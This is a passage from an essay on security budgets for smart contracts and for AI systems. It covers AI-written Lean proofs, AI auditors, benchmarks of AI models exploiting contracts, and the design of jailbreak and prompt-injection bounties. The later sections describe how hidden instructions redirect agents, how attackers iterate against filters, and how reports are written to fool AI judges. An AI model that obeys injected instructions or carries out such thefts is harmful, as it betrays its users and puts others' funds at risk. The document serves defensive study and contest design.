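2. An agent writes the proof in Lean, a language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows.

Under the finished theorem, which has extra conditions for some contracts, a call to the contract from any state either runs out of its allowance of computation or gives the same result as the model. The theorem requires no assumptions about the outside contracts that the bytecode calls, which removes one of the main difficulties in proving properties of smart contracts.

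The agents proved 35 contracts. The researchers measured nine of them closely, including the core contracts of the lending protocols Morpho Blue and Compound III. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took 6 to 35 hours on each of the nine proofs. Four needed only the initial instruction, and the other five needed two to six human inputs. At the average rate, a proof for the hypothetical protocol's 4,000 lines would take about 90 hours.

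The researchers did this work in one month on two subscriptions at $200 each. That understates the full cost. The nine proofs used about 3.9 billion tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, and a flat subscription price may not reflect the cost of such heavy use. The project also relied on a library of 49,000 lines of Lean and on people who could resolve the agents' questions. Even so, the work cost far less than months of expert time.

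AI also makes it easier to keep a proof up to date. After each of several changes to the source code of Safe, a widely used wallet, an agent repaired the proof in less than two hours, compared with the 18 hours the original proof took. But changing how the compiler worked took 11 hours and 14 human inputs. A team that adds features every month could repair its proofs after each change, but it could hardly hold a new contest every time.

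Outsiders can also check the proofs. Five of the nine measured contracts match code running on Ethereum, apart from values set at deployment and one piece of metadata. Lean took between 7 and 46 minutes to check each of those five proofs. The check doesn't depend on the AI's honesty or competence, but outsiders still have to trust the mathematical model of Ethereum. Two of the proofs stalled because of a bug in that model, which the researchers had to fix.

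The main limitation is that the readable model comes from the contract itself. If the source code rounds in the wrong direction, a faithful model does too, and the agent can still prove that the two agree. Someone still has to state that a share must never lose value, and prove that the model satisfies this. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou prove a property of this kind for a simple token, that users' balances always add up to the total supply, but they don't do so for the lending protocols.

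AI can also write properties, but this needs care. *VerusEval* (2026), which evaluates AI-written specifications for Rust programs, notes that a specification can omit a requirement, exclude valid inputs or be vacuous, and still pass verification. An owner who asks an AI for "a verified contract" might therefore get a correct proof of something unimportant. As proofs become cheaper, more of the budget should go to people who decide what to prove and then look for missing properties.

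### Dividing the $400,000

The team with the hypothetical lending protocol could decide what to buy as follows:

1. **List the losses that would ruin the protocol.** State each one as a plain sentence, such as "nobody can withdraw more than they own".
2. **Sort the sentences by what they depend on.** If a sentence depends only on the protocol's own records and arithmetic, try to prove it. If it depends on outside prices, other protocols or administrators, write down the assumptions and pay people to attack them.
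3. **Prove the properties with the real arithmetic where possible.** Where the prover runs out of time, record every simplification, then use fuzzing and human reviewers on the part that the simplification hides.
4. **Give the contest's researchers the properties and assumptions.** They can then look for missing properties and false assumptions, and needn't spend their time on what the team has already proved.
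5. **Repeat the relevant work after every change.** Rerun the proofs, and pay someone to review the new code and decide whether it needs new properties.

Len advises putting at most half of the initial budget into contest prizes, and a smaller share for larger projects. He also recommends hiring an audit firm before the contest, to review the design and prepare the code, and again afterwards, to review the repairs. His employer, Runtime Verification, would benefit if clients followed this advice. But an independent reason to limit the prizes is that doubling them probably doesn't double the number of faults people find.

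Suppose there is a 30% chance that the code contains a critical fault, and a $100,000 contest would catch it 60% of the time. The remaining risk is 12%. If the team spends another $100,000 on prizes and this raises the catch rate to 70%, the risk falls to 9%. Suppose the team instead spends the second $100,000 on proving properties that half of all critical faults would violate, and the proofs expose 90% of those faults. If the contest is equally likely to catch faults that violate the properties and faults that don't, the risk falls to 12% × (1 − 0.5 × 0.9), or 6.6%.

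With these invented figures, proof is the better purchase if more than about 28% of critical faults would break a property the team has written. In Zhang and colleagues' sample, accounting errors and failures to update related records made up 121 of the 341 contest bugs, or 35%. Properties about balances seem well suited to catching these two types, but the team would not have thought of the right property every time. The choice between proof and larger prizes is therefore closer than it looks from the 6.6% alone, and it depends mostly on how good the team is at writing properties.

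A reasonable split might be:

| Purchase | Amount |
|---|---|
| Private audit, including a review of the design | $90,000 |
| Writing and proving the main properties | $80,000 |
| Specification contest | $20,000 |
| Audit contest | $100,000 |
| Review of repairs and later changes | $50,000 |
| Bug bounty payments in the first year | $60,000 |

The two contests take 30% of the budget, well below Len's limit. The private audit comes first because a lending protocol depends heavily on outside prices, and a firm can question that part of the design before the team spends money on proofs about it. The specification contest is cheap and should come before the audit contest, so that the team has time to prove the best new properties and fix any faults they expose.

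The $60,000 for the bounty would cover three critical bugs at the median payment. The team needs separate money for the maximum reward and for protecting its keys.

The full $400,000 budget is 0.8% of the $50 million at stake. If a critical fault would lose everything, the budget pays for itself if it lowers the chance of that loss by 0.8 percentage points. In the example, the first contest alone lowers it by 18 points. The team should therefore consider raising the budget before spending much time on how to split it.

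The right split between proof and paid attackers also depends on the code. A team should spend more on proof for a small contract that does complicated arithmetic and will never change, and more on attackers for a protocol that relies on many outside contracts. If the prover can't handle the hypothetical protocol's share calculation without simplifying it, the team should move some of the prize money to reviewers and fuzzing for that calculation, because the Balancer fault was in arithmetic that the proofs had simplified away.

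## Handling AI auditors and AI-written reports

AI models that can write proofs can also search code for bugs, sometimes for only a few dollars. Contest and bounty organizers therefore have to decide whether to pay for bugs that a model could have found, and how to handle people who use models to write many wrong reports.

### Paying people alongside AI

V12, a Zellic tool, combines language models with static analysis, the older practice of checking code without running it. Code4rena treated V12's findings as known and did not pay for them. Zellic expected this to discourage people from submitting AI output and to save clients money.

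With a fixed prize pool, though, the exclusion mostly shifts money to the remaining findings. In the earlier $100,000 example, three people shared a high-severity finding worth $25,600. If V12 had already found that fault, the sole finder of the other high-severity fault would get about $62,700 instead of $41,800, and the two finders of the medium-severity fault would get $14,100 instead of $9,400. The client would pay the same total, but only for faults that V12 missed.

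V12's early results suggest that researchers lost little from the exclusion of its findings. Zellic entered the tool in six contests on the rival platforms Cantina, Sherlock and HackenProof, where judges accepted two high-severity findings, two medium, four low and nine informational. In one contest, 69 of the 323 researchers also reported V12's high-severity finding. Fifteen others reported the second one. Under Code4rena's formula, a high-severity finding with 70 reporters is worth about 0.0001 shares, compared with 10 for a sole finder. Excluding the finding that 69 researchers also reported would cost them almost nothing and spare the judge 69 reports.

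A better tool would also find the faults that only one or two people notice, which earn specialists most of their money. Under the standard refund terms, if the tool found every high- and medium-severity fault, the researchers would share only $4,000 for two weeks' work. A client with a very good tool may therefore need to guarantee part of the prize pool.

The exclusion also gives researchers no reason to check the tool's list. A researcher who proves that a listed fault would allow theft earns nothing, so the client has to separate real faults from false alarms without researchers' help. A vague entry might also disqualify a fault that the tool never properly identified. A fair rule would count a fault as known only if the list gives its root cause and the harm it allows, and would let researchers read the list before they start.

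The Ethereum engineering company Nethermind took a different approach with AgentArena, where AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out a task in many steps) compete for the prizes. The agents' builders earn the money by making software that works on many protocols, and they may never read the client's code themselves.

AgentArena's *Reward Distribution* gives a high-severity finding 16 points and a medium 8. Each duplicate removes one point, down to a minimum of 4 or 2, and the agents that found the fault split the rest equally. In the sample calculation, a pool of about $100 pays $28.57 for a high that one agent found, but only $3.27 to each of six agents that found another. This reduces the value of common findings more slowly than Code4rena's formula:

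| Reporters of a high | Total value at AgentArena | Total value at Code4rena |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 94% | 85% |
| 6 | 69% | 44% |
| 13 | 25% | 14% |

A gentle reduction in rewards for duplicate findings seems reasonable when many agents use the same few models and will often find the same faults. But it also makes it more profitable to cheat by entering copies of an agent. If one rival has found the same high-severity fault, a builder with one agent gets 7.5 points, while a builder with three copies gets 9.75, or 30% more. Code4rena's formula limits the gain in shares to 13% in the same situation. Copying an agent takes almost no effort, so a platform with these rules needs to limit how many agents each builder can enter.

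In August 2026, Sherlock launched Audit Engine, which combines general models, specialised AI auditors and human researchers in one review. An AI judging system checks their reports and merges duplicates. The client gets a single list of faults and measurements of how each participant performed.

The choice of measurement matters if a client uses it to decide whom to pay. Suppose a review confirms 20 faults. AI systems find 14, and a researcher finds 8, including 6 that the AI systems also found. The researcher covered 40% of the faults but added only two to what AI found. Paying for coverage would mostly reward work that AI had already done, whereas paying for additions would encourage the researcher to go straight to the parts that AI handles badly, though nobody knows in advance which those are.

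Sherlock tried using human and AI auditors together on Heimdall V2, software for the Polygon network, with more than 200 participants and systems. AI auditors were among the best for coverage, but no single approach came close to finding everything. Sherlock sells the service and gives no figures for the results, so it is hard to tell how much the human auditors added.

### What AI can find and exploit

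In February 2026, OpenAI, the investment firm Paradigm and the security firm OtterSec released EVMbench, a set of test problems based on 120 vulnerabilities from 40 audits, mostly public contests. In the detection test, an AI agent reviews the code and writes a report, and another model checks how many of the known vulnerabilities the report contains. In the exploitation test, the agent attacks contracts on a private blockchain, and a program checks whether the money moved.

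The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reports the best results on EVMbench, where Claude Opus 4.6 detected 45.6% of the vulnerabilities and GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 72%. The two percentages cover different sets of vulnerabilities, since the exploitation test used only 24, according to Cantina. EVMbench concludes that finding a vulnerability is harder than exploiting it, citing an agent whose exploitation score rose from 65.2% to 95.7% when people gave it hints.

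OpenZeppelin (2026) objected that the models may have seen the answers. Most of the audits date from 2024 and 2025, while Opus 4.6's training data runs to May 2025 and GPT-5.2's to August 2025. OpenZeppelin also checked some of the newer vulnerabilities and found at least four "high-severity" ones that don't work. One supposedly lets an attacker drain deposits by pushing a subtraction below zero, but the contract's version of Solidity cancels any transaction that does this. An agent that rightly ignored all four would lose 3.3 percentage points. That could change the order of closely ranked models, but it wouldn't change the overall results much unless many more labels are wrong.

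In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) tested the first objection with 22 thefts that happened after the release of every model they used. They also tried 26 combinations of models, settings and scaffolds (the programs that let a model read files and run commands). Opus 4.6 came first again, detecting 47.5% of the original vulnerabilities and 13 (65%) of the 20 new ones for which it had a graded result. Memorised answers therefore can't explain all of its success, though the new cases may have been easier, because each had only one fault and all or nearly all the agents detected six of the faults.

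Exploitation went much worse. Five agents had up to six hours on each of the 22 thefts, and none of the 110 attempts made a profit. The agents mostly read code and looked up balances without settling on a plan.

In the contest project Abracadabra, every agent missed a calculation that rounded in the wrong direction, the kind of fault that a proof about share values can catch. In another project, Sequence, Opus 4.6 marked a component as secure even though it contained a high-severity fault. An owner should therefore give little weight to an AI report that calls code safe.

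Other tests show that AI can carry out a theft from start to finish. Xiao, Killian and colleagues worked with Anthropic to build SCONE-bench from 405 contracts that thieves had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Each agent got the source code, a private copy of the blockchain and an hour to make a profit. Given eight attempts at each contract, ten models together exploited 207 of the 405. Three models also exploited 19 contracts that thieves had attacked only after the models' training data ended. Those thefts would have taken up to $4.6 million.

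*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) reports results for newer Anthropic models on 12 thefts that became public after the models' training data ended. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12, taking $35 million in simulation, $15 million more than the next model. Cheng and colleagues calculate that the simulated takings of Anthropic's recent models doubled every 0.7 months. That trend is less convincing than the 12 successes, because a few contracts holding large sums can account for most of the total. In the original study, two contracts accounted for 92% of the post-training value.

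The change from 0 of 110 to 12 of 12 is partly due to different tests. Mythos Preview had eight attempts at each theft, and the original SCONE-bench gave agents a million ether or BNB to start with. With that much money, agents don't need to arrange large loans, which was one of the steps the agents failed at in Peng and colleagues' test. But Mythos Preview also beat other Anthropic models on the same problems, so some of the change reflects real improvement.

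Later models are even better at attacking ordinary software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known faults in Chrome's JavaScript engine into attacks. On a newer version built from faults dating from June to August 2026, Astra scored 39% and OpenAI's previous leading model scored 5.5%. Astra also found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities during that test.

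The best models can now find serious faults in smart contracts and exploit them to steal funds without human help. They don't find every fault, but one is enough for a theft.

### The cost of reading reports

Elastic, a software company with a bug bounty on HackerOne, estimates that a senior engineer spends 30 to 60 minutes on a typical report, while sending one takes almost no effort. Contest judges face the same problem. Code4rena named "LLM-generated nonsense" in its spam policy and could suspend people without notice for sending a lot of it.

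In February 2026 Sherlock compared its own AI auditor with two general models on code from a 2024 contest. An independent researcher graded the reports. Sherlock's *Web3 Audit Benchmark* gives these results:

| System | Reports | Vulnerabilities | Informational | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 8 | 3, including a duplicate | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16 | 1 | 1 | 14 |
| Sherlock AI v2.2 | 38 | 21 | 0 | 17 |

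The comparison's setup favours Sherlock's product. Its tool went through several stages of checking, while the general models, which are also old now, had a single prompt that asked for 8 to 20 findings, which encourages padding. But many people probably paste code into a chatbot and submit the output. Three systems, each run once, produced 35 invalid reports, which would take 18 to 35 hours to read at Elastic's rate.

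Bad reports may be shrinking as a share of the total. Lee (2026), in *Navigating the AI Wave*, writes that HackerOne received more reports in the third quarter of 2026 than in any earlier quarter, but that the ratio of useful reports to noise is improving. That is good for security, though owners still need more staff to read the reports and more money to pay for the valid ones. The bounty platform Intigriti has had a sharp rise in first-time submitters since September 2025, and suspects that AI has made it easier to start.

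Owners can also use AI to read reports. At Elastic, HackerOne's AI screens reports first, Elastic's own system reviews those that pass, and a person makes every final decision. Nitu argues in *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage* that a general model can't review reports reliably until someone teaches it the product's design, known false alarms and rules on duplicates. The hypothetical team could give such a system the team's specification and the list of known faults from its contest.

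People can also write reports to fool an AI reader. Peng and colleagues gave three models 120 wrong reports, each starting with a claim that its findings matched the correct answers. One model accepted four, and the other two accepted one each. A bounty owner should expect an AI reader to accept more wrong reports than this, because these models could compare each report with the correct answers, which nobody has for live code.

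### What the remedies cost newcomers

A refundable deposit makes guessing more expensive. Suppose a valid report earns R and the sender loses a deposit D if the team rejects it. Ignoring the effort of writing it, a report is worth sending if its chance of success is above

D / (R + D)

With a $50 deposit and the median critical bounty of $20,000, someone who sends reports breaks even if about 1 in 400 is valid. At that rate, the owner spends 200 to 400 hours finding one valid report. A $500 deposit would raise the break-even rate to about 1 in 41.

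The larger deposit would also deter honest beginners. An experienced researcher can afford to lose a few deposits to wrong rejections, but a student who has found a real fault may not want to risk $500 on a stranger's judgement. One remedy is to refund the deposit for careful reports that turn out to be wrong. Audit Engine already has an "Invalid but Interesting" category for useful analysis that isn't a valid finding, and a bounty could use a similar category to decide on refunds.

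Reputation-based submission limits cost beginners nothing up front, but the Sherlock newcomer who found seven high-severity bugs in a first contest could have submitted only two of them under Code4rena's limits for a verified beginner. Such limits seem worthwhile only if beginners can earn exceptions during the contest, such as a higher limit after each report the judge accepts.

Requiring a proof of concept is the best of the common remedies because it tests the claim regardless of who makes it. It also works for AI-written reports. The security company XBOW built an AI tool that reported 285 vulnerabilities and reached the top of HackerOne's US ranking. According to NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads the work, credits this success to confirming findings with fixed, repeatable checks rather than a language model.

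Even a proof of concept that runs can be wrong. In one of the invalid EVMbench findings, it checked an out-of-date balance in the middle of a transaction, so it seemed to work even though the contract would have cancelled the whole attack at the end. SCONE-bench uses a better test, which runs the complete attack on a copy of the live blockchain and checks whether the attacker ends up richer. Faults that freeze money need a different check, such as whether an ordinary user can still withdraw.

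Beginners may find it hard to write proof-of-concept exploits, and AI doesn't always help. At launch, the public version of GPT-6 Astra refused to create them, though OpenAI planned to loosen this restriction within weeks and widen access through a separate programme. Until such access is easy to get, requiring a proof of concept favours people who can write exploits themselves or have permission to use less restricted models.

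The hypothetical team could accept unlimited free reports from anyone whose attack passes an automatic test, and require deposits and limit submissions only for other reports. A newcomer with a subtle argument about prices or administrators, rather than a working theft, would still have to pay or wait, so the team should allow each person at least one free written report.

### Whether cheap search helps owners or thieves

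Before launch, owners have an advantage because they can search the code first and know what it is supposed to do. Zellic reports that V12 detects faults in 1inch, SIR Trading, MonoX and Grim that earlier auditors missed and thieves exploited to steal about $66 million in total. This evidence is retrospective, and the training data for V12's language models may include accounts of the older cases, which date from 2021. Still, Grim's fault was an ordinary re-entrancy bug that a cheap scan before launch could well have caught.

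An owner who searches first and fixes everything an AI tool finds can still leave faults for a thief who uses the same tool more thoroughly. Results vary from run to run, so a thief who tries eight times may find something the owner missed in one attempt. Thieves can also come back with better models. Suppose this year's model finds 65% of the faults in some code and next year's finds 90%, including all the earlier ones. If the owner searches only this year and fixes what the model finds, next year's thieves can find 25% of the original faults, compared with 90% if nobody had searched.

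The strongest argument that thieves will benefit more is therefore about old contracts. Xiao and colleagues ran two models on 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known vulnerabilities. Each model found two new faults, which would have earned a thief $3,694. GPT-5 did this for $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. That leaves a profit of only about $200, but most of the spending went on contracts where the model found nothing, so a thief who chose targets more carefully could earn more. The computing needed for a successful exploit had also fallen by about 70% over four generations of Claude models. As searching gets cheaper, contracts that hold only a few hundred dollars become worth attacking.

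The two vulnerable contracts also show how hard it is to protect code whose developers can't be reached. In the first, a function meant only to calculate rewards added tokens to the caller's balance. The developers didn't answer, and while the researchers were arranging a rescue with the Security Alliance, an anonymous whitehat recovered the money and returned it to its owners. In the second, anyone could claim fees if a token's creator hadn't named a recipient. The researchers found no way to contact the developer, and a thief used the fault to take about $1,000 four days after the AI found it.

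Immunefi counted a record number of incidents in the first half of 2026, though total losses were lower. This fits the idea that thieves are turning to smaller targets, but it is weak evidence because the count includes incidents caused by stolen keys and other problems that have little to do with searching code.

Companies that make AI models can give defenders a head start. Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. The head start may be short. Critics mentioned in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of security tests, and Cheng and colleagues expected models of this level to be widely available within 6 to 12 months.

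Cheap AI bug-finding probably makes new code safer if its owner runs several tools, each more than once, and fixes what they find. Old code is likely to become more dangerous unless somebody keeps checking it for bugs. The hypothetical team should scan its contracts again whenever a clearly better model appears, even if the code hasn't changed, and pay for this from the $50,000 it set aside for later reviews. An abandoned contract has no such budget, no team to adopt the Safe Harbor agreement, and often no one who can repair it.

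## Running a bounty or red-teaming contest for an AI system

AI developers also pay strangers to attack their products. The usual target is a language model that answers questions, or an agent that uses such a model to read files, browse websites and take actions. Attackers mostly use ordinary words. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer wants it to refuse, and a universal jailbreak is a single method that works on many such requests. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other text that an agent will read, and the agent follows them instead of its user's instructions.

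Anthropic and OpenAI have run bounties for universal jailbreaks, mainly on questions about biological and chemical weapons. Gray Swan, an AI red-teaming company, has run larger contests on AI agents with support from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. Developers can borrow a lot from smart contract contests, including payment by result and graded severity, but some of the most useful parts don't carry over to AI systems.

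### Defining the harm

A protocol's team can describe most of what it fears as lost money, but an AI developer first has to decide which answers or actions would be harmful and then write criteria that a judge can check.

For a bounty that began in 2024, Anthropic gave participants ten "forbidden" queries and let them use any method. A universal jailbreak counted only if the model answered all ten in detail. In 2025 OpenAI asked for one prompt that would get GPT-5 to answer ten questions about biological and chemical risks from a new chat, without setting off its moderation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the list to five questions.

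A fixed list of questions lets a developer compare safeguards, but it covers only a small sample of the dangerous questions people could ask. It also reflects a guess about who the attacker is. Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because it thinks they pose the greatest risk of real harm. That makes sense for an attacker who knows little and needs help with every step, but an expert stuck on one step needs only one answer. A developer should therefore record partial successes too, even if it pays less for them.

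Harm is easier to define for agents because their actions leave evidence. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the company Reflection, lists the harms in Gray Swan's recurring prompt-injection contest, which include leaking private data, destroying data, compromising a system and making unintended payments. A program can check whether a file has disappeared or money has left an account. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a contest with a stricter test, in which an attack succeeded only if the agent did the harm and its final reply to the user showed no sign of it.

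The developer should also list harmless requests that the model must still answer. A model that refuses everything would pass any jailbreak test, just as a contract that never pays anyone satisfies the rule that it must not owe more than it holds. Anthropic's first prototype refused too many harmless questions to be practical.

The terms also need to name the product, because an agent consists of a model and the software around it, called a harness. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face warns that testing only the model may miss the effect of the harness. OpenAI limited its GPT-5.5 bounty to one product, Codex Desktop. If nobody had succeeded there, the result would have provided little evidence about the security of the same model in a product with different tools and filters.

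### Choosing who may attack

Anthropic started with invited participants and later opened a public challenge. OpenAI has kept its biology bounties closed to the public. Applicants must give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted must sign a non-disclosure agreement (OpenAI, 2026). In July, OpenAI turned the GPT-5.5 bounty into an ongoing private programme that also covers newer models.

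Secrecy is easier to justify here than in most audit contests, because a successful report may contain dangerous information and the method may also work on other companies' models. But selecting participants by experience can exclude the kind of outsider who wins audit contests. One compromise is to let anyone attack a model using harmless stand-ins for the dangerous questions, then invite those who succeed to try the real ones. The developer would have to check that its safeguards treat the stand-ins the same way as the real questions.

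When an AI model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer has a record of every attempted attack, because nobody outside the company can copy the model. A protocol team never learns how many attacks failed, because researchers can copy the blockchain and attack it privately. In Anthropic's public challenge, 339 people had more than 300,000 chats with the model, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. A developer loses this advantage if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because attackers can then experiment on their own machines.

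When a contest includes several companies' models, the organisers also have to stop people from concentrating on the most famous one. In the contest on hidden instructions, Gray Swan gave the 13 models random names for each participant and listed them alphabetically by those names, so the model selected by default was effectively random. Otherwise, a model might look weak only because it came first on the list and received the most attacks.

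The organisers also turned off most models' step-by-step reasoning to make the ranking fairer to models that have none. The ranking is therefore less useful to a customer who will run a model with its reasoning on.

### Setting the rewards

A protocol can tie its reward to the funds at risk. A jailbreak has no such price, because nobody can say how many dollars of harm an answer about a pathogen would cause. If the answer helped to start an epidemic, the harm could be enormous, but the chance of that from any particular answer is tiny and unknown. Developers have therefore picked round numbers:

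| Programme | Full success | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, unreleased safeguards, 2024 | A new universal jailbreak | Up to $15,000 |
| HackerOne and Anthropic, public challenge, 2025 | Passing all eight levels | $55,000 among four teams |
| OpenAI, GPT-5, 2025 | One prompt for ten questions | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5, April 2026 | One prompt for five questions | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, July 2026 | A universal jailbreak | $50,000 |

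These sums are small compared with the largest smart contract bounties. A researcher who could earn $15,000 a month elsewhere would need a 60% chance each month of winning $25,000, or a 30% chance of winning $50,000, to do as well on average. People also take part for reputation, out of curiosity, or because they care about the result, but a developer can't assume that skilled people will search for months for prizes of this size.

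A bounty can persuade a tempted thief to report a bug in a smart contract instead of exploiting it, but someone who wants to make a weapon isn't going to report a jailbreak for $50,000. A jailbreak bounty has to work by recruiting honest people to search first, so a developer could set the reward by deciding how much searching it wants. Suppose it wants ten skilled people to search for a month, and their time is worth $150,000 in all. If there is a 20% chance that one of them will succeed, the reward must be $750,000 to cover their time on average.

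Paying testers only for successful attacks gets more expensive as the safeguard improves. At some point it is simpler to pay ten people for a month and offer a smaller bonus for success. The developer then knows that somebody did the testing, although people on a fixed fee have less reason to keep trying.

Graded rewards carry over well from blockchain bounties to AI contests. For GPT-5, OpenAI offered $10,000 to the first team to get answers to all ten questions using several prompts, and said it might pay smaller amounts for partial wins. Those smaller payments are entirely at OpenAI's discretion, so researchers face the same problem as with a blockchain bounty's "up to" reward. A published reward for getting six or eight answers would be more convincing.

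OpenAI also promised the full $25,000 only to the first person to succeed. This limits the cost, but gives someone who finds the same jailbreak a day later little reason to report it. In an audit contest, the number of people who find each fault helps show how many faults remain undiscovered. A developer that wants this information should pay something for independent duplicates, at least those that arrive before the fault is repaired.

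### Judging success

A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, whereas a smart contract exploit usually either works or fails. The judge therefore has to run each attack on a model more than once, and the rules should state how many times and how often the attack must succeed.

A method that works on each question 90% of the time, independently, would answer all ten questions in a single pass only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). With five questions, it would succeed 59% of the time. If the judge allows three passes through the ten questions, the chance that at least one pass is perfect rises to 72%. Shortening OpenAI's list from ten questions to five may therefore have made the task much easier, unless the five were harder.

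A real attacker can ask again whenever the model refuses and collect the answers over several days. A method that fails the official test because it doesn't get every answer in one pass may therefore still be dangerous, which is another reason to count partial successes.

The judge also needs to decide whether an answer is good enough to be harmful. A judge without the right training might count a long, confident answer as a success even if it would be useless in a laboratory. Grading with another model is much faster, but participants may learn to write attacks that fool that model. It seems best to let a model sort the answers and have specialists check any that would earn a large reward.

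Even then, some cases are hard to classify. Four teams passed every level of Anthropic's public challenge. One used a universal jailbreak, two used several separate jailbreaks, and one used a method that HackerOne called "borderline-universal". A dispute over such a label could involve tens of thousands of dollars, so the organisers need an appeal procedure.

Agent contests come closer to a yes-or-no proof of concept, but their success rates depend on what the organisers count. In the contest on hidden instructions, participants could try an attack in a chat without submitting the result to the automatic judge. Suppose someone makes 100 attempts and submits the best five, of which four succeed. Those four successes are 80% of submissions but 4% of attempts. A developer could truthfully publish either figure as the success rate, so readers need to know how it was defined.

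*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports that 464 people made 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. Every model failed at least some of the time, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both now old models. Even at the lower rate, an attacker would succeed about five times in 1,000 attempts.

### Repairing, retesting and publishing

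When a smart contract rounds in the wrong direction, a programmer can correct the line, and that attack never works again. AI developers usually can't trace a model's vulnerability to a line of code. They can train the model on examples of the attack or add a filter that blocks them, but a slightly different wording may still get through.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate models that filter the main model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples generated from written rules about what to allow and what to block. In Anthropic's own tests, the first public version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. An attacker who tried 50 different methods, each with an independent 4.4% chance, would still have about a 90% chance of at least one success. The four teams that passed every level of the public challenge beat filters of this kind.

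Repairs can also break useful behaviour, so the developer needs to rerun the harmless requests along with the attacks. The developer should test three groups of attacks separately: those in the original reports, variations by the people who found them, and new attacks by people who haven't seen either. If only the attacks in the original reports stop working, the developer has probably taught the system to recognise those attacks without fixing much else.

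Developers have to keep retesting as their models change. Anthropic held another bounty in 2025 to test an updated version of its classifiers before deploying it. Gray Swan's contest on prompt injection ran in late 2025 and at least five more times by August 2026. *Beam Model Technical Report* says that Reflection and other developers are sponsoring a three-week bounty on agents as companies deploy them, and calls it the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge so far. That description comes from a sponsor, but testing the full product is clearly better than testing a model in an artificial setting.

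Old attacks are useful in these later rounds. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on an earlier Gray Swan contest in which participants made 1.8 million attacks on 22 agents in 44 scenarios, more than 60,000 of which succeeded. The organisers turned the best attacks into a benchmark. Nearly all the agents they tested broke most of the policies within 10 to 100 attempts, and attacks written for one model often worked on others.

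That last result makes publication difficult. A contest platform can publish a contract's fault after the owner repairs it. If an AI developer publishes a jailbreak after repairing its own model, the method may still work on a competitor's model, or on one whose weights people have already downloaded. The developer can still publish the product and version, the rules, the number of participants, their hours and attempts, and every success by severity. It can send the methods privately to other affected developers. Before the contest starts, it should promise to do both, so that it can't decide to publish only if the results look good.

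A whitehat rescue has no close equivalent for an AI model in use. A company can block an attacker's account or shut down a model it hosts, which gives it much more control than the owner of an unchangeable contract has. But nobody can take back a dangerous answer that someone has already read. Some harm done by agents can be undone, since a bank may reverse a payment and a backup may restore a file, but leaked data can't be made secret again. Once a model's weights are public, the developer can't recall them.

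### What a clean result rules out

Suppose participants make 3,000 attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The largest p that would still produce such a result 5% of the time comes from:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives p ≈ 3 / 3,000, or 0.1%. The developer can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 0.1%. This isn't very reassuring for a product with many users, because a rate just under 0.1% would still allow about 1,000 successes in a million attempts. To lower the limit to one success in a million, the contest would need about three million failed attempts and no successes.

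The calculation also makes the system look safer than the results justify, because attempts by people who are trying to win are not independent. If one person sends 100 versions of the same bad idea, all 100 will probably fail together. Suppose 30 people made the 3,000 attempts, and each had only one real idea. That gives 30 independent trials, and the upper limit on the share of ideas that would succeed is about 9.5%.

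Attackers also learn from failed attempts. They notice which wording gets a partial answer and revise it, so the hundredth attempt may have a far better chance than the first. Once somebody succeeds, they can repeat the method and share it. A model could withstand 3,000 attempts and then fail on most of the next million because everyone is using the method that worked on attempt 3,001. The formula measures the success rate of the attacks tried in the contest, but the developer wants to know how hard it is to find a better attack.

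In the first of Anthropic's two early tests, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours on a prototype system, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. This wasn't evidence that none existed. The hours can't be treated as separate attempts, so it makes more sense to count people. With no successes among 183 people, the 95% upper limit on the share of similar people who would succeed is about 1.6%. At that rate, five or six of the 339 people who entered the later public challenge would succeed, and one team did find a clear universal jailbreak. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic had changed the system to refuse fewer harmless questions and the challenge used different levels.

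Anthropic's later version of the classifiers did better. Participants made about 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours and found one serious vulnerability. How easily other people could find and reuse that vulnerability matters more than the very low success rate.

A developer can learn more from a contest by testing the participants too. It could secretly weaken the model's safeguards on a few topics and count how many of these weaknesses participants report, much as a specification contest uses broken copies of a contract. Suppose they report 60%. If the developer initially thought there was a 50% chance that the real system had a universal jailbreak, and participants would find it with the same 60% probability, a contest that finds none lowers that chance to 0.2 / 0.7, or about 29%. The planted weaknesses may be easier to find than real ones, in which case the remaining chance is higher than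 29%.

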